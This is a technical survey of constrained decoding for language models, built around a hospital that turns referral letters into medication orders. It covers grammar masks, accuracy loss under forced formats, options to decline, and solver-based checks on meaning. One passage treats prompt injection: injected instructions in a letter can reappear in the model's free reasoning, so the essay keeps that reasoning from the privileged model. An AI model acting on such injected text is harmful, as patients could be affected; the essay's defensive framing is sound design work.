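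Staying close to the model's own ratios isn't always better, though. Suppose A is "Give heparin" and B is "Give saline", and the model usually continues A with a dose in units, which the hospital's grammar doesn't allow. Grammar-aligned decoding would then pick heparin less often just because of how the model usually writes heparin doses. If the drug in the letter was heparin, plain masking would get it right more often.

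Plain masking could still get the rate badly wrong. If the model would otherwise write "1000 units" one digit at a time, the mask allows "100" but blocks the last zero because 1,000 is out of range. The grammar then allows only " mL", so the order is for 100 mL per hour. Geng and colleagues give a similar hypothetical case, in which a mask blocks the comma in "89,000" and the model writes "890000".

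The engine could help detect such cases. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that the distortion at each step is the logarithm of 1/Z, so it grows as Z falls from 1 towards 0. The hospital could record the lowest Z in each order and send orders with very low values to a pharmacist. This wouldn't catch errors that the model makes confidently in the correct format.

### What the guarantee covers

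*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that if the engine is exact, any completed output belongs to the language the grammar defines. This does not guarantee that the model will finish or that the output means the right thing.

Developers usually limit the length of a model's output, so an output can be incomplete. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the software stops at the limit and returns whatever the model has written so far. In the hospital's language, "Give heparin at 20 mL per hour for 1" is recognizably incomplete because every order ends with "hours". If orders ended with a bare number, a program couldn't distinguish a complete order for 1 hour from an order for 12 hours that was cut off after the "1". A language for safety-critical messages should therefore require every message to have a fixed ending.

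The procedure also assumes the model writes left to right. Diffusion language models fill in several positions at once, so checking each position separately isn't enough. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, give the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, but combining the first character of ".1" with the second of "1." gives "..". They solve the problem exactly for any rule a finite-state machine can express.

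Valid output can also be harmful. A full SQL grammar accepts a command that deletes every patient's record, just as the order language accepts a fatal dose of heparin. A designer can prevent the deletion by leaving such commands out of the grammar, but can't leave out a dose that is right for some patients and wrong for others.

### Why a grammar needs a way to decline

If a referral letter contains no clear order, a mask built from the hospital's grammar would force the model to invent one. Similarly, *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) notes that a model choosing among ten tools has to pick one if its grammar leaves out "None".

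Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested how often models invent answers. The study asked thirteen models to describe the public reaction to a social media post, but gave them only the number of likes and replies, not the text of the replies. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2 per cent of trials when it wrote in prose, and in all 40 trials when the prompt gave it a JSON schema with a required field for sentiment. It never invented one when the schema also allowed "insufficient evidence".

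Those tests didn't use a mask, which would have prevented the models from breaking the format. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it in all 40 trials with required fields, explaining in prose why it couldn't fill them in honestly.

Usman then applied real masks to five open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models invented answers in 98 to 100 per cent of trials without the "insufficient evidence" option, and in 100 per cent with it. They used the option only 12 times, always for a less important field about how controversial the post was. A model therefore needs a way to decline, but that may not be enough, so the hospital should test its own model on letters that contain no order.

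The option's place in the grammar also matters. If the model can write "No clear order" only at the start, it can no longer decline once it has written "Give heparin at". A letter may name the drug clearly but leave out the rate, so each field needs its own value for "unknown".

### Writing controlled English under a mask

Masks can also restrict a model to a controlled sublanguage of English. Shin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers*, used this method to turn questions into database queries. When a user asks which meetings Alice has on 2 January, the model writes "meeting whose date is jan 2 and whose attendee is alice", and an ordinary program converts this into a query. The mask allows only text that the program can convert.

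Shin and colleagues compared this with having the model write the query notation directly, with and without a mask. The table shows how often GPT-3's queries returned the right answer, averaged over eight subjects.

| What the model writes | With a mask | Without a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled English | 77% | 63% |
| Query notation | 66% | 51% |

Both the mask and the English-like wording helped. But GPT-3 dates from 2020, and the advantage of controlled English may not carry over to newer models, which were trained on far more code. Even in this study, that advantage shrank to about two percentage points for BART, a smaller model that Shin and colleagues trained on the task.

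Their sublanguage is much smaller than a full controlled natural language such as Attempto. They built the mask for each subject from a list of all its sentences up to a certain complexity. Nobody can list every Attempto text, and a mask for Attempto would also have to track which earlier nouns "it" or "the pump" could refer to.

Kuhn (2012), in *A Principled Approach to Grammars for Controlled Natural Languages and Predictive Editors*, designed a grammar notation for editing software that shows people every word that could come next in an unfinished sentence. The notation handles references back to earlier words and covers a large subset of Attempto. A decoding engine could turn the same list of words into a mask of allowed tokens by working out which tokens can begin or continue each word. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) took its masks from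 the parser of Grammatical Framework, a toolkit that developers also use to build controlled natural languages.

With such a mask, every sentence the model completed would parse and have exactly one meaning, but that meaning could still be the wrong one, as with "A doctor signs every order".

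## Does forcing a format make a model's answers worse?

The hospital's quarantined model may have to calculate as well as copy numbers. If a letter specifies 1,000 units of heparin an hour and the hospital's bags contain 50 units per mL, the model must work out that the rate is 20 mL per hour before it can fill in the order. Constrained decoding guarantees a well-formed order, but several experiments have found that models reason less accurately when they must answer in a fixed format. In the largest of these experiments, most of the loss in accuracy came from asking for the format, not from the mask that enforces it. Models recover most of the loss if they can reason in ordinary prose first, but ordinary software can't check that prose.

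### The first measurements

The concern goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which found that models often reasoned less accurately in formats such as JSON. Asked to join the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 57 per cent in prose but 2 per cent in JSON mode, where it always gave its answer before its reasons. However, classification often improved. When choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, Gemini 1.5 Flash was right 85 per cent of the time in JSON mode and 42 per cent in prose.

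In *Say What You Mean* (November 2024), Kurt objected that the prompts were unequal. One JSON-mode prompt included the instruction "You must use the tool" but never mentioned JSON or described a tool. Kurt rewrote the prompts and reran the reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model scored 78 per cent with structured output and 77 per cent without. On the last-letter task, it scored 77 per cent with structured output and 73 per cent without.

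Kurt's employer, .txt, sells structured-output software, but researchers elsewhere also found faults in the prompts. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen and colleagues point to two prompts that told the model to choose one of "four" options and then listed seven. These faults weaken the case against masks, but they don't affect the finding that a model does badly when it has to answer before it reasons.

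### Separating the request from the mask

When developers switch to structured output, they usually both ask for a format in the prompt and have the software apply a mask. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effects of these two changes separately. It tested ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on competition maths, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing.

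Six of the models were open-weight (anyone can download and run them) and had 3 to 32 billion parameters. On the three reasoning tasks, Lee and colleagues made 144 comparisons between formatted answers and ordinary prose, half of them with a mask. Formatted answers were worse by a statistically significant margin in 72 comparisons and better by one in 4. The effect was greatest in maths, where formatted answers were significantly worse in 40 of 48 comparisons. Only 7 of the 48 comparisons on science questions showed a significant difference in either direction.

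On average, asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered them by another 1.6. The mask also raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 per cent, so a developer whose software rejects invalid output would usually accept the further drop in scores.

Length may explain much of the loss. Formatted answers were shorter than the same model's prose answers 71 per cent of the time. Correct answers became wrong most often where the format changed the length most, in either direction. The loss on reasoning tasks nearly disappeared when a model could reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering.

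The results were different for the four closed models, which users can reach only through their makers' services. The table shows the average change from prose on the reasoning tasks, in percentage points.

| Model | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| grok-4.1-fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

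The three newer models scored almost as well, and often better, when the prompt only asked for a format. But gpt-5.4-nano scored much worse when a mask enforced any format except JSON. Its maths score fell by 59.4 points under an XML grammar because it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained it to write JSON under a mask and that this training did not carry over to other grammars.

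*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports the opposite split between request and mask for three open models on GSM8K.

| Model | Change when the prompt asks for JSON | Further change when a mask enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +4.2 | −1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +5.7 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.4 | −25.3 |

The study covers one task and three models, so it doesn't overturn the larger one, but it does show that we can learn little about a particular model from an average. Lee and colleagues' own figures vary too. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored about 6.5 points lower on maths when JSON was enforced than when it was requested.

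### What the proof guarantees

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a mask can't make a correct answer less likely. Let the correct answer consist of the tokens t₁ to tₙ. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for tᵢ, given the prompt, the reasoning and the earlier tokens of the answer. As before, Zᵢ is the total probability of the tokens that pass the mask at step i. Then:

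1. Without the mask, P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.
2. The mask divides each pᵢ by Zᵢ, so P_mask(answer) = P(answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ).
3. Every Zᵢ is above 0 and at most 1, so P_mask(answer) ≥ P(answer).

Suppose the correct heparin order has a probability of 0.30 without the mask. If the first tokens that the mask allows have a total probability (Z) of 0.40, and the mask blocks nothing after that, the order's probability rises to 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. If the mask only ever blocks tokens to which the model gives zero probability, the order's probability stays the same.

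The proof has three assumptions:

- The correct answer satisfies the constraint.
- The prompt and the reasoning are the same with and without the mask.
- At every step, the mask leaves at least one token that the model might choose.

A badly designed grammar can break the first assumption. If a patient needs 250 mL per hour and the grammar allows at most 200, the mask prevents the model from writing the correct order. Formatting rules can have the same effect. Models often wrap JSON in a Markdown code block, and a mask that forbids the wrapper blocks answers that a more tolerant program would have accepted.

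Studies of masking disagree partly because they score badly formatted answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues counted wrapped JSON as wrong. Almost none of Gemma 2's unmasked JSON on GSM8K was valid, so it scored 0 per cent without a mask and 86.7 per cent with one. Lee and colleagues searched badly formatted output for the answer, so unmasked models could still get credit for it. The stricter count is more relevant to a hospital whose software rejects anything outside the grammar.

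A mask that covers the reasoning breaks the second assumption, because the model may then reason differently. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such a mask can make answers better or worse. The models in Lee and colleagues' experiment reasoned inside the format, so their average loss of 1.6 points is compatible with the proof.

Even when all three assumptions hold, the proof doesn't limit the number of wrong answers. The same division raises the probability of every valid string, right or wrong. In the earlier example of openings A and B, if only the valid strings starting with B were correct, the mask would add 1 percentage point of correct answers and 81 points of wrong but valid ones. Without the mask, those outputs would have failed to parse, and a pharmacist could have dealt with them.

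### Format, validity and reasoning constraints

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of constraint. A format constraint fixes the shape of the output but lets the answer field hold any string. A validity constraint also limits the answer itself, for example to exactly four letters. A reasoning constraint fixes part of the reasoning, for example by making the model begin with "Let's think step by step".

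The table shows accuracy on the last-letter task, in per cent. The models reasoned freely and then wrote the answer in JSON.

| Model | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

Format constraints hardly mattered here because the models already wrote valid JSON most of the time. Validity constraints helped more, by up to 17.4 points. In one case the model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then answered "oya". When a mask required four letters, it wrote "oyaa".

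The four-letter rule works because it excludes the mistakes these models tend to make. The hospital's closed fields are also validity constraints, but they would help less with the errors that matter most in a hospital, because the grammar allows a tenfold overdose.

Reasoning constraints gave mixed results. The fixed opening phrase generally improved maths scores but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by 6.6 points on problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. To write a useful constraint of this kind, a designer must already know which way of reasoning leads to the answer.

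### Small models and long schemas

Wrong but valid answers also become more common in practice. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. In one condition the prompt only asked for JSON, and in another a mask enforced a schema with a single answer field.

| Share of outputs | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
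|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct, in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct and valid | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong but valid | 49.5% | 88.9% |

With the mask, a program that accepts only valid JSON would have received almost as many correct answers as without it, but nearly twice as many wrong ones. Accuracy fell for two of the three models and rose for the third, SmolLM2, which often broke the format without the mask.

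Ray also had a model with 1.5 billion parameters turn 200 requests into calendar entries, with and without a mask that enforced the schema. Every entry was valid in both cases, but the share with correct details fell from 91.5 per cent without the mask to 48.0 per cent with it. Nearly all the errors were in the duration. For example, when asked for a 30-minute meeting, the model booked 180 minutes.

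The mask alone can't explain this result if the proof's assumptions held. The model gave a correct and valid entry 91.5 per cent of the time without the mask, so an exact mask with the same prompt should have done at least as well, apart from chance. Something else, such as the prompt, may also have changed, or the engine may have enforced more than the schema requires, such as a fixed order of fields. Ray doesn't identify the cause but found that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which engine applied the mask.

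*Inference for Reasoning Models* describes a similar test, with the results the proof predicts. Without enforcement, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B wrote valid function calls every time, and enforcing the schema left their accuracy unchanged at about 55 per cent. Qwen3-8B wrote valid calls 84.5 per cent of the time without enforcement. Enforcing the schema made all its calls valid, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52.0 to 57.5 per cent.

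Long schemas can make a model's answers worse even without a mask. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models 100 hard maths problems and a 1,774-character JSON schema with fields for the known values, the approach and each step. As a control, Fan asked for the same contents in prose.

| Model | Brief request, prose | Detailed request, prose | Detailed request, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
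| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku lost accuracy mostly because it ran out of tokens. Almost half its JSON answers reached the limit of 2,048 tokens, and its score rose to 84.0 per cent when the limit was 8,192. This may help explain why Lee and colleagues, who used much simpler schemas, found no loss for the same model. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit, and raising it barely improved the model's score.

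Shorter schemas lowered scores far less. Haiku scored 90.3 per cent with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. But removing the reasoning field can be worse than adding many other fields. GPT-4o fell from 58.7 to 17.0 per cent when the schema had only an answer field.

Fan concludes that forcing a format lowers a model's accuracy when the problem is close to the limit of what the model can do. If so, even a strong model should lose accuracy on hard enough problems. When Claude Opus 4.7 had to use a format, its accuracy fell from 96.2 to 91.0 per cent on competition maths and by 4.0 points on graduate-level science. The drops are statistically significant only when combined, and Fan decided to combine them after seeing the results.

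The evidence that Sonnet is unaffected is also weaker than the table suggests. In two later reruns with the long schema, it scored 60 and 63 per cent. Fan attributes the difference to changes in Anthropic's service, because Sonnet's other scores stayed the same, but could not verify this.

Developers should count the wrong answers that pass validation, because Ray's experiments show that a mask can make such answers more common. Fan's results show that developers should also keep schemas short, leave room for reasoning and set a generous length limit.

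### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

Lee et al., Ray, Fan, and Nguyen et al. all recommend letting a model solve a hard problem before it has to follow the format.

- In two-pass generation, the model answers in prose, and a second call converts the answer into the required format.
- In-Writing, the method in *Thinking Before Constraining*, needs only one call. The model writes freely until it produces the token that would normally end its output. The engine then switches on the mask, and the model adds the structured answer.
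- CRANE, by Banerjee and colleagues (2025), switches between free text and a grammar whenever the model writes a special pair of brackets.
- Some models can reason in a hidden scratchpad before they start the visible answer.

Two-pass generation was significantly more accurate than answering directly in the format in 42 of Lee and colleagues' 72 comparisons and less accurate in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Using a scratchpad raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average but lowered it in 11 comparisons. Fan had models reason before writing the JSON in the same reply, which recovered 80 per cent of Haiku's loss and 87 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's. In a smaller test by Ray, four small models scored 40.7 per cent when they reasoned first and 26.8 per cent when a mask allowed only an answer.

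The next table is from *Constrained Decoding*. In every column, a mask enforces the final format and limits the answer. The columns differ only in where the reasoning appears.

| Task and model | Reasoning inside JSON | In-Writing | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 71.8% | 77.8% | 77.1% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B | 91.9% | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| Last letters, Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 71.0% | 71.3% |
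| Last letters, Qwen3-8B | 79.6% | 76.4% | 73.5% |
| Last letters, Qwen3.5-9B | 88.9% | 92.8% | 91.6% |

Letting the model reason freely greatly improved Llama 3's results on the last-letter task but made only a small difference for the newer Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3-8B did slightly better when restricted to JSON.

In-Writing takes less compute than two passes because it adds only 5 to 20 tokens, whereas a second call must read the whole first answer. But the mask must switch on at the right moment. When Nguyen and colleagues let an opening brace trigger the mask as well, accuracy on GSM8K fell by more than 30 per cent because the mask interrupted the reasoning.

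They also report that In-Writing beat CRANE by up to 32 per cent on symbolic maths. The comparison isn't quite fair, since they marked their own outputs by hand and took CRANE's scores from its paper. But they identify a real weakness in CRANE's setup. Its grammar left out functions such as rounding, so the mask blocked answers that needed them.

### What free reasoning costs a checker

With any of these methods, a program can check the final answer against the grammar but not the reasoning that led to it. In one example from the In-Writing paper, five dancers swap partners several times, and the model must say who Bob ends up with. The model gets the second swap wrong, pairing Bob with Lola instead of Sam, but because of a later swap its final answer is still correct, so a check of the answer field would find nothing wrong. In another problem, the same kind of mistake could lead to a wrong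 answer that still fits the grammar.

The hospital can restore part of the check by asking for a few intermediate values. After reasoning freely, the model could fill in the dose of 1,000 units per hour and the strength of 50 units per mL, as well as the rate of 20 mL per hour. A program could then repeat the division and compare the strength with the pharmacy's records, but it still couldn't check whether the letter specified 1,000 units.

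Free reasoning can also repeat an instruction injected into the letter, so the controller must not pass the reasoning to the privileged model. If the hospital saves the reasoning for a pharmacist, it should treat that text as untrusted.

### What may carry over to controlled English

Most of these experiments used JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, which structure the text but usually don't restrict the sentences inside it. A controlled natural language does restrict the sentences, so it could have a larger effect on accuracy, especially if the model has to reason in it.

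A small experiment in *Constrained Decoding* suggests that models answer less accurately when a mask blocks their preferred words. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then blocked both words and allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. The researchers still asked for the blocked words in the prompt, so the drop is probably larger than it would be with a controlled vocabulary explained in the prompt. The result shows that the prompt and mask should agree. If a mask allows "start" but not "begin", for example, the prompt should use "start" too.

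The failure of gpt-5.4-nano under non-JSON grammars is another reason for caution, because a mask for controlled English would also enforce a non-JSON grammar. However, a mask made GPT-3 more accurate when Shin and colleagues had it write database queries in controlled English. That task required translation more than reasoning, and any sentence GPT-3 wrote outside the sublanguage without a mask was useless.

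The likely loss in answer quality therefore depends on how much of the output is in controlled English. If the model reasons freely and writes only its conclusion in a language such as Attempto, the JSON results suggest that a strong model's answers would be only slightly worse. If the reasoning must also be in Attempto, so that a program can check each step, the proof gives no guarantee and the JSON results are weak evidence.

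Even the JSON results may not apply to current models. The strongest model in these experiments, Opus 4.7, is older than claude-opus-5, which Tsuchida and colleagues tested on coding rules. Newer models may lose less accuracy on the same problems, but if Fan is right, they could still lose some on harder ones.

For most referral letters, the hospital should expect little or no loss of accuracy. Copying a drug and two numbers is closer to classification than to competition maths, and Lee and colleagues also expect smaller effects for simple extraction. The risk is higher for letters that require a calculation. The hospital could run its own model on a few hundred past letters, with and without the mask, and count the orders that pass every check but differ from what the doctor requested.

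## How far can a machine check what a model's output means?

A grammar allows an order for 200 mL per hour even when the correct rate is 20, so catching the error requires a check on meaning. Controlled natural languages make part of that check possible. If each sentence has a fixed translation into logic, a program called a solver can prove that an order contradicts a rule or complies with it. But if a language model produced the formulas from ordinary prose, they may not mean what the prose meant. No solver can rule that out, because it works only on the formulas it receives.

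### From an order to a verdict

Too much potassium in the blood can stop the heart. Suppose the hospital has this rule, with an invented threshold: "If a patient has a potassium level above 5.0 then no order gives potassium chloride to the patient." Ann's latest reading is 5.6, and the assistant proposes an order for her, "Give potassium chloride at 100 mL per hour for 4 hours."

1. A parser turns the order into facts. If o stands for the order, they are drug(o) = KCl, rate(o) = 100 and duration(o) = 4. The session adds patient(o) = Ann.
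2. A parser for the rule language produces ∀x (level(patient(x)) > 5.0 → drug(x) ≠ KCl). In words, for every order x, if the patient's level is above 5.0, the drug is not potassium chloride.
3. Ordinary software copies level(Ann) = 5.6 from the record.
4. The solver searches for a way to make all these statements true together. Since 5.6 is above 5.0, the rule requires drug(o) ≠ KCl, but the order has drug(o) = KCl. The solver reports a contradiction, and the hospital's software blocks the order.

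Solvers that combine logic with arithmetic in this way are called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers. Z3 is a widely used one.

It is safer for the hospital to check whether compliance follows from the known facts than whether it is merely consistent with them. If nobody has measured Ann's potassium, the solver can make everything consistent by assuming a level of 4.0, and the order passes. To check whether compliance follows, the solver assumes that the order breaks the rule and looks for a contradiction with the known facts.

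| Ann's reading | Are the order and the rule consistent? | Does it follow that the order complies? |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | No | No |
| 4.2 | Yes | Yes |
| None | Yes | No |

A programmer could check this one rule with one line of code. A solver is more useful when rules interact. If another protocol requires potassium chloride for every patient on furosemide, a drug that lowers potassium, the solver can search for a case where the two rules conflict. It would return a patient on furosemide with a potassium level above 5.0, perhaps before any such patient arrives.

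Attempto's parser already produces logic, but many projects need a smaller language for a particular solver. *A General Framework for Representing Controlled Natural Language Sentences* (Caruso, Dodaro and colleagues, 2025) presents CNLWizard, a tool for building such languages. The developer lists the permitted sentence patterns in a configuration file, and CNLWizard generates a grammar and outlines of the functions that translate each pattern. Some common patterns come ready-made, such as "There is a user with id equal to 1" and constraints that begin "It is prohibited that". The targets include SMT solvers and answer-set solvers, which search for sets of facts that satisfy a list of rules.

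The developer writes the rest of the translation functions, so a sentence means whatever its function produces. A mistake in a function affects every sentence of that pattern in the same way, and testing can find it. The meaning also depends on the solver. Answer-set programs commonly treat a fact as false if they can't derive it, so a rule that blocks potassium chloride "when there is a high reading" would allow the order for a patient with no reading.

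### Two errors that parse and pass

If a pharmacist writes the rule in the controlled language, a parser translates it without a language model, and the remaining risk is that the pharmacist wrote the wrong thing. But most hospital rules exist only in ordinary prose. A language model might have to translate "Potassium chloride is not for anyone running above 5.0", and it could drop the "not" or change the number.

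| Rule after translation | Potassium chloride, level 4.2 | Potassium chloride, level 5.6 | Saline, level 5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| "Not" dropped: above 5.0, every order gives potassium chloride | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Threshold changed to 6.0 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Both wrong versions parse, and neither contradicts itself. A test on a patient with a normal level can't distinguish either version from the correct rule. A test with an order for saline would expose the dropped negation, but only a test with a level between 5.0 and 6.0 would expose the wrong threshold.

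Lehmann, Gattogi and colleagues give a small example of the same problem in *Language Models as Controlled Natural Language Semantic Parsers*. A system that translates "What is two plus two" as 2 × 2 gets the right answer from the wrong query.

Such errors are common. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) collected 950 translations that language models had produced from 197 problems. Of these, 260 differed in meaning from the reference translation but led the solver to the same verdict. The share was almost the same, at 27 per cent, among the 2,591 model translations they used for training. Both sets exclude translations that failed to run, so these figures describe the errors that can remain after the easy checks.

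### How often models translate faithfully

Published accuracy figures vary widely with the text, the model and the answer key. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) had three small models translate sentences into first-order logic. The translations were faithful for 66 to 74 per cent of the short, simple sentences in three standard benchmarks, but for only 23 per cent of longer sentences that combined seven to ten properties or relations. Of the 3,000 translations of longer sentences, 1,712 parsed, and 1,020 of those were wrong. Newer models have surpassed all three, so these figures are probably far too pessimistic for a current model, but the effect of length is more likely to carry over. Beg and colleagues see a similar pattern in software specifications, where models do better on single assertions than on complete contracts. The hospital should therefore translate its rules one at a time.

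At the other end of the range, *NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports accuracies of 96.4 and 100 per cent for translation into temporal logic on two filtered datasets. Before testing, the researchers removed 48 per cent of the benchmark data because it was ambiguous or inconsistent, and a hospital could not discard its own rules in this way. In the same study's work on driving law, the main obstacle was the gap between the law's words and the fixed list of conditions available to the formulas. The ward has this problem too, since somebody must decide that "running high" refers to the latest laboratory reading.

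Ambiguity also limits what an accuracy figure can mean. Clark and Katz cite human audits in which up to 48 per cent of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. An answer key with only one reading per sentence marks some good translations as wrong and can mark a reading that the sentence's author didn't intend as correct.

A controlled language can serve as an intermediate form, as it did in Shin and colleagues' database queries. Lehmann and colleagues trained models on questions paired with database queries, and the models needed considerably less training data when the target was a controlled language. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) uses an intermediate form for temporal logic and converts it to the formula with a fixed mapping. In both designs, the model can still lose meaning when it translates into the intermediate form.

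### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service built on this chain, which An, Bayless and colleagues describe in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Models first turn a company's policy document into variables and rules for an SMT solver, and staff can inspect and correct the result. When a chatbot answers a customer, several models translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. The solver then tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the policy.

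In one example, the solver caught an error in a chatbot's answer that two Claude models from 2025 had judged valid. A park charges $50, less in the low season, with a discount for older visitors, optional credits and a tax. The chatbot tells an older visitor that $35.40 is not enough in the low season. Paying in cash costs $35.75, but the solver found that buying $15 of credits for $9 brings the total down to $35.34.

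AWS's launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The paper reports a similar number, but for what it calls soundness, the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. Its test set has 563 questions and answers about policy documents, of which 377 are valid. The researchers made most of the invalid ones by altering conditions or reversing claims. They ran each item three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

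| What the measure counts | Three translations must agree | One translation |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that are not wrong approvals ("soundness") | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| Invalid answers approved | 10 of 558 (1.8%) | 27 of 558 (4.8%) |
| Approvals that were right | 94.4% | 92.2% |
| Valid answers approved | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) | 317 of 1,131 (28.0%) |

A service that approved nothing would score 100 per cent for soundness. An and colleagues acknowledge this by reporting the other measures alongside it. The stricter version's accuracy, the share of its decisions that were correct, was 42.4 per cent.

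In a simpler method, three runs of a language model judged the answers directly and had to agree. They approved 30 invalid answers, three times as many as the AWS service, but also 366 valid ones, more than twice as many. Of their approvals, 92.4 per cent were right, against 94.4 per cent for AWS, a difference that could be due to chance. On this test, the service approved fewer invalid answers mostly because it approved fewer answers overall. However, it gives reasons that a person can check, because it names the rules behind a verdict or shows a case in which the answer would be wrong.

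No one had corrected these policies by hand. In a case study on an airline's refund policy, several hours of human correction raised the share of valid answers approved from 25.0 to 45.5 per cent and cut the number of invalid answers approved from two to none. But the test had only 18 invalid answers, and the team had used some of the test questions while correcting the policy.

A chatbot can revise an answer that fails the check. Three rounds of revision raised approvals from 9 to 46 per cent on policies from six businesses, but the service itself determined which revised answers were valid. Retries also raise the chance that a wrong answer will be approved, from 1.8 per cent for one attempt to about 5 per cent for three, if the attempts are independent. In a separate test with up to ten revisions, the service approved an answer to only 1 of 14 questions whose answers weren't in the source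 text, while model-based judges approved answers to between 9 and 14.

Automated Reasoning checks report problems but don't block anything, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, so the customer's software must handle the problems. Greenlight, a newer AWS product, blocks an agent's tool calls when they violate company policy, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*.

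### Translating back into English

Habib and colleagues' access-control system caught most of its unfaithful rules by translating them back into English for comparison with the original. If the potassium rule has lost its "not", the omission should be visible in the English version. This method did much worse in other tests.

Singh and colleagues measured how well several methods rank faithful translations above unfaithful ones that give the same verdict. A score of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Back-translation scored 0.578, while a 27-billion-parameter model they trained for this task scored 0.950 on the same items. The trained model still only estimates whether a translation is faithful, and it learned from reference translations that may themselves not match what the author meant.

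In Clark and Katz's version, a small model turned each formula into English and back into logic, and a solver compared the two formulas. On one benchmark, this check accepted 90 per cent of correct translations but rejected only 22 per cent of translations with a deliberate error. A wrong formula can pass because the solver never compares it with the original sentence. Even when a check does use the original sentence, the model translating the formula into English may replace an odd rule with a more sensible one.

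Palumbo and colleagues reduce that risk by hiding the original policy from the model that translates back. They check coverage separately, by numbering the requirements and tracing each one to a rule, because back-translation can't reveal a requirement that never became a formula.

A controlled language makes it more reliable to translate formulas back into English, because a program can render each one with a fixed template. AWS does this for customers who don't read logic, using patterns such as "if … then …" without a model that could add something the formula doesn't contain. For the potassium rule with the dropped "not", the template would produce "If a patient has a potassium level above 5.0 then every order gives potassium chloride to the patient". A pharmacist would still have to read that sentence and notice that the rule is wrong.

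### Why independence matters

Another remedy is to have two translators work on the same text and accept the result only if they agree. Suppose each gets 5 per cent of rules wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of cases. If they make errors on the same sentences, both can be wrong in up to 5 per cent. The table applies these rates to 10,000 rules.

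| How the errors arise | Rules that both get wrong |
|---|---|
| Independently | 25 |
| 300 confusing rules mislead both, and the other errors are independent | About 304 |
| The same rules mislead both every time | 500 |

When both translators are wrong, they may still disagree, which would reveal a problem. If they share a misreading, they are likely to agree on it, so shared errors are the most likely to go undetected.

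The AWS figures suggest that translations in real systems are far from independent. With one translation, the service approved 4.8 per cent of invalid answers. If three translations had failed independently at that rate, all three would have failed together about once in 9,000 cases, so 558 decisions should have produced no wrong approvals, but there were 10. This is partly because all the translations rely on the same policy rules, which a model had also written. If those rules are wrong, agreement about the customer's question won't reveal the error.

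Voting has the same weakness. In *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), a model proposed several formulas for each of 20 security requirements, and experts judged which were safe to enforce. The most common meaning among the formulas was unsafe for 5 of the 20 requirements. Agreement among samples still provides some information. In Singh and colleagues' test, it scored 0.863 on the ranking measure with five samples, far above back-translation, though on a different mix of items.

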